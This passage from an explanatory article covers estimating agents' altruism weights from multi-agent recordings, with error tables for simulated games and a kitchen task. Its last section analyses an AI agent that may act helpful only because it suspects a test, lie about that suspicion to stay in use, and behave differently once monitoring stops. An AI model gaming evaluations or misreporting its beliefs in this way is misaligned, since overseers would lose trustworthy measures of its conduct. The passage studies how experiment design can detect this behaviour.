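The rank condition is hard to check in practice, so Villin and Dimitrakakis turned the idea into a statistical method. It first infers which policies each group is probably following. It then searches for rewards and values of λ that make each agent's policy close to a noisy best reply to the others in all the groups at once. Their other method takes far longer because it calculates the equilibrium for each candidate set of rewards and compares it directly with the recordings.

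They tested both on simulated agents. The random games had 512 states and three players drawn from four agents, which made four groups possible. In the kitchen, two of three chefs worked at a time, and each valued cooking soup, delivering it or both. The chefs were all selfish or slightly hostile, with λ between −0.25 and 0. Every method got the same total amount of data, whether it came from one group or several. In the table, random guessing would produce an error of 1.

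| Method | Error in λ, random games | Error in λ, kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| Two-step method, several groups | 0.024 | 0.008 |
| Two-step method, one group | 0.352 | 0.076 |
| Equilibrium method, several groups | 0.040 | Not tested |
| Equilibrium method, one group | 0.059 | Not tested |
| MAMQL, an existing method, one group | 0.855 | 0.080 |

Observing several groups made a large difference to the two-step method. The equilibrium method did surprisingly well with one group, so the ambiguity in the theory needn't ruin an estimate if the method starts with good assumptions about likely payoffs. It was less reliable in four-player games, where observing five of the 15 possible groups was enough to reduce the errors substantially. The drawback of using more groups was that each supplied less data.

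These are squared errors, which makes them look smaller than they are. If a random guess can fall anywhere from −5 to 5, the range the methods used, an error of 0.024 means that the estimate of λ is typically off by about 0.6. With three players, that is about 0.3 in the altruism weight on each other agent. An estimate this accurate can distinguish a strong altruist from an enemy, but often can't show whether an agent will cooperate in a given prisoner's dilemma. By the same calculation, the typical error in the kitchen was about 0.26, as wide as the range of the chefs' true values.

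The kitchen results are more impressive for payoffs. The error in the chefs' estimated payoffs was 0.016 with several groups, compared with 0.225 with one group and 0.330 for MAMQL. To test whether the lower error mattered, Villin and Dimitrakakis replaced one chef with an AI that used the estimated payoffs and any λ they chose, from hostile to altruistic. With payoffs estimated from several groups, raising the AI's λ helped the remaining chef almost as much as it would have if the AI had known the true payoffs.

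Raising λ didn't help the chef when it used MAMQL's estimates, and sometimes did harm. A higher weight makes an agent work harder for what it believes its partner wants, so raising the weight can't make up for a mistaken belief. Part of MAMQL's disadvantage came from having data on only one pair of chefs. The two-step method also did badly with one pair, though somewhat better than MAMQL.

All of these agents were simulated and behaved as the theory assumes. The experiments therefore show that the method can work when its assumptions hold, but they do not show that people or independently built AI systems satisfy those assumptions.

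### An agent that may know it is in a test

An experimenter can control much more with an AI agent than with a person, for instance by erasing its memory between choices and running many copies. The experimenter can therefore rule out most explanations other than altruism for a helpful choice.

| Other explanation | Design that rules it out |
|---|---|
| Expectations about the partner | A recipient who can't act, or a program whose rule the agent knows |
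| Future reward or reciprocity | One choice per copy, for a recipient it has no history with and won't meet again |
| Error | The same choice many times, at several costs and gains |
| Payoffs of its own | The same task for recipients who benefit from different outcomes |
| A habit of picking options by position | The same options in several orders |

None of these designs removes the incentive to pass the test. Suppose an agent thinks there is a probability p that it is in a test, and passing by looking helpful is worth v to it. It will pay a cost c to give someone b if

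αb + pv ≥ c.

A selfish agent with pv = 2 will pay up to 2 to give someone 5, and so will an agent with an altruism weight of 0.4 and no interest in passing. If the gain rises to 10, the altruist will pay up to 4, while the selfish agent will still pay only 2. Varying the gain can therefore expose a selfish agent that only wants to look helpful, but not one that knows what an altruist would do and copies it.

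A copying agent will stop helping when the cost exceeds what passing the test is worth to it. If the experimenter is sure that pv is at most 2, an agent that pays 4 to give someone 10 must have a weight of at least (4 − 2)/10, or 0.2. Refusals are easier to interpret because the experimenter doesn't need to know pv. If looking helpful is what passes the test, an agent that won't pay 4 to give 10 has a weight of at most 0.4.

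Perhaps nobody knows how much an agent values passing a test. If the result decides whether the agent stays in use or goes back for more training, pv (the chance it assigns to a test times the value it places on passing) could exceed any loss that a test can impose. Asking the agent how likely it thinks a test is, as Bellemare and colleagues asked their proposers, won't settle this, since an agent with a reason to act helpful also has a reason to misreport what it suspects.

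The best remaining design places the choices in the agent's ordinary work, where they have real consequences and look like any other choice. The agent then assigns the same probability to being watched during the test as it does in use, so the estimated altruism weight at least predicts how it will behave in similar work. But if the agent suspects that someone is always watching, the estimate still includes the reward for looking helpful, and will be too high if the monitoring ever stops.
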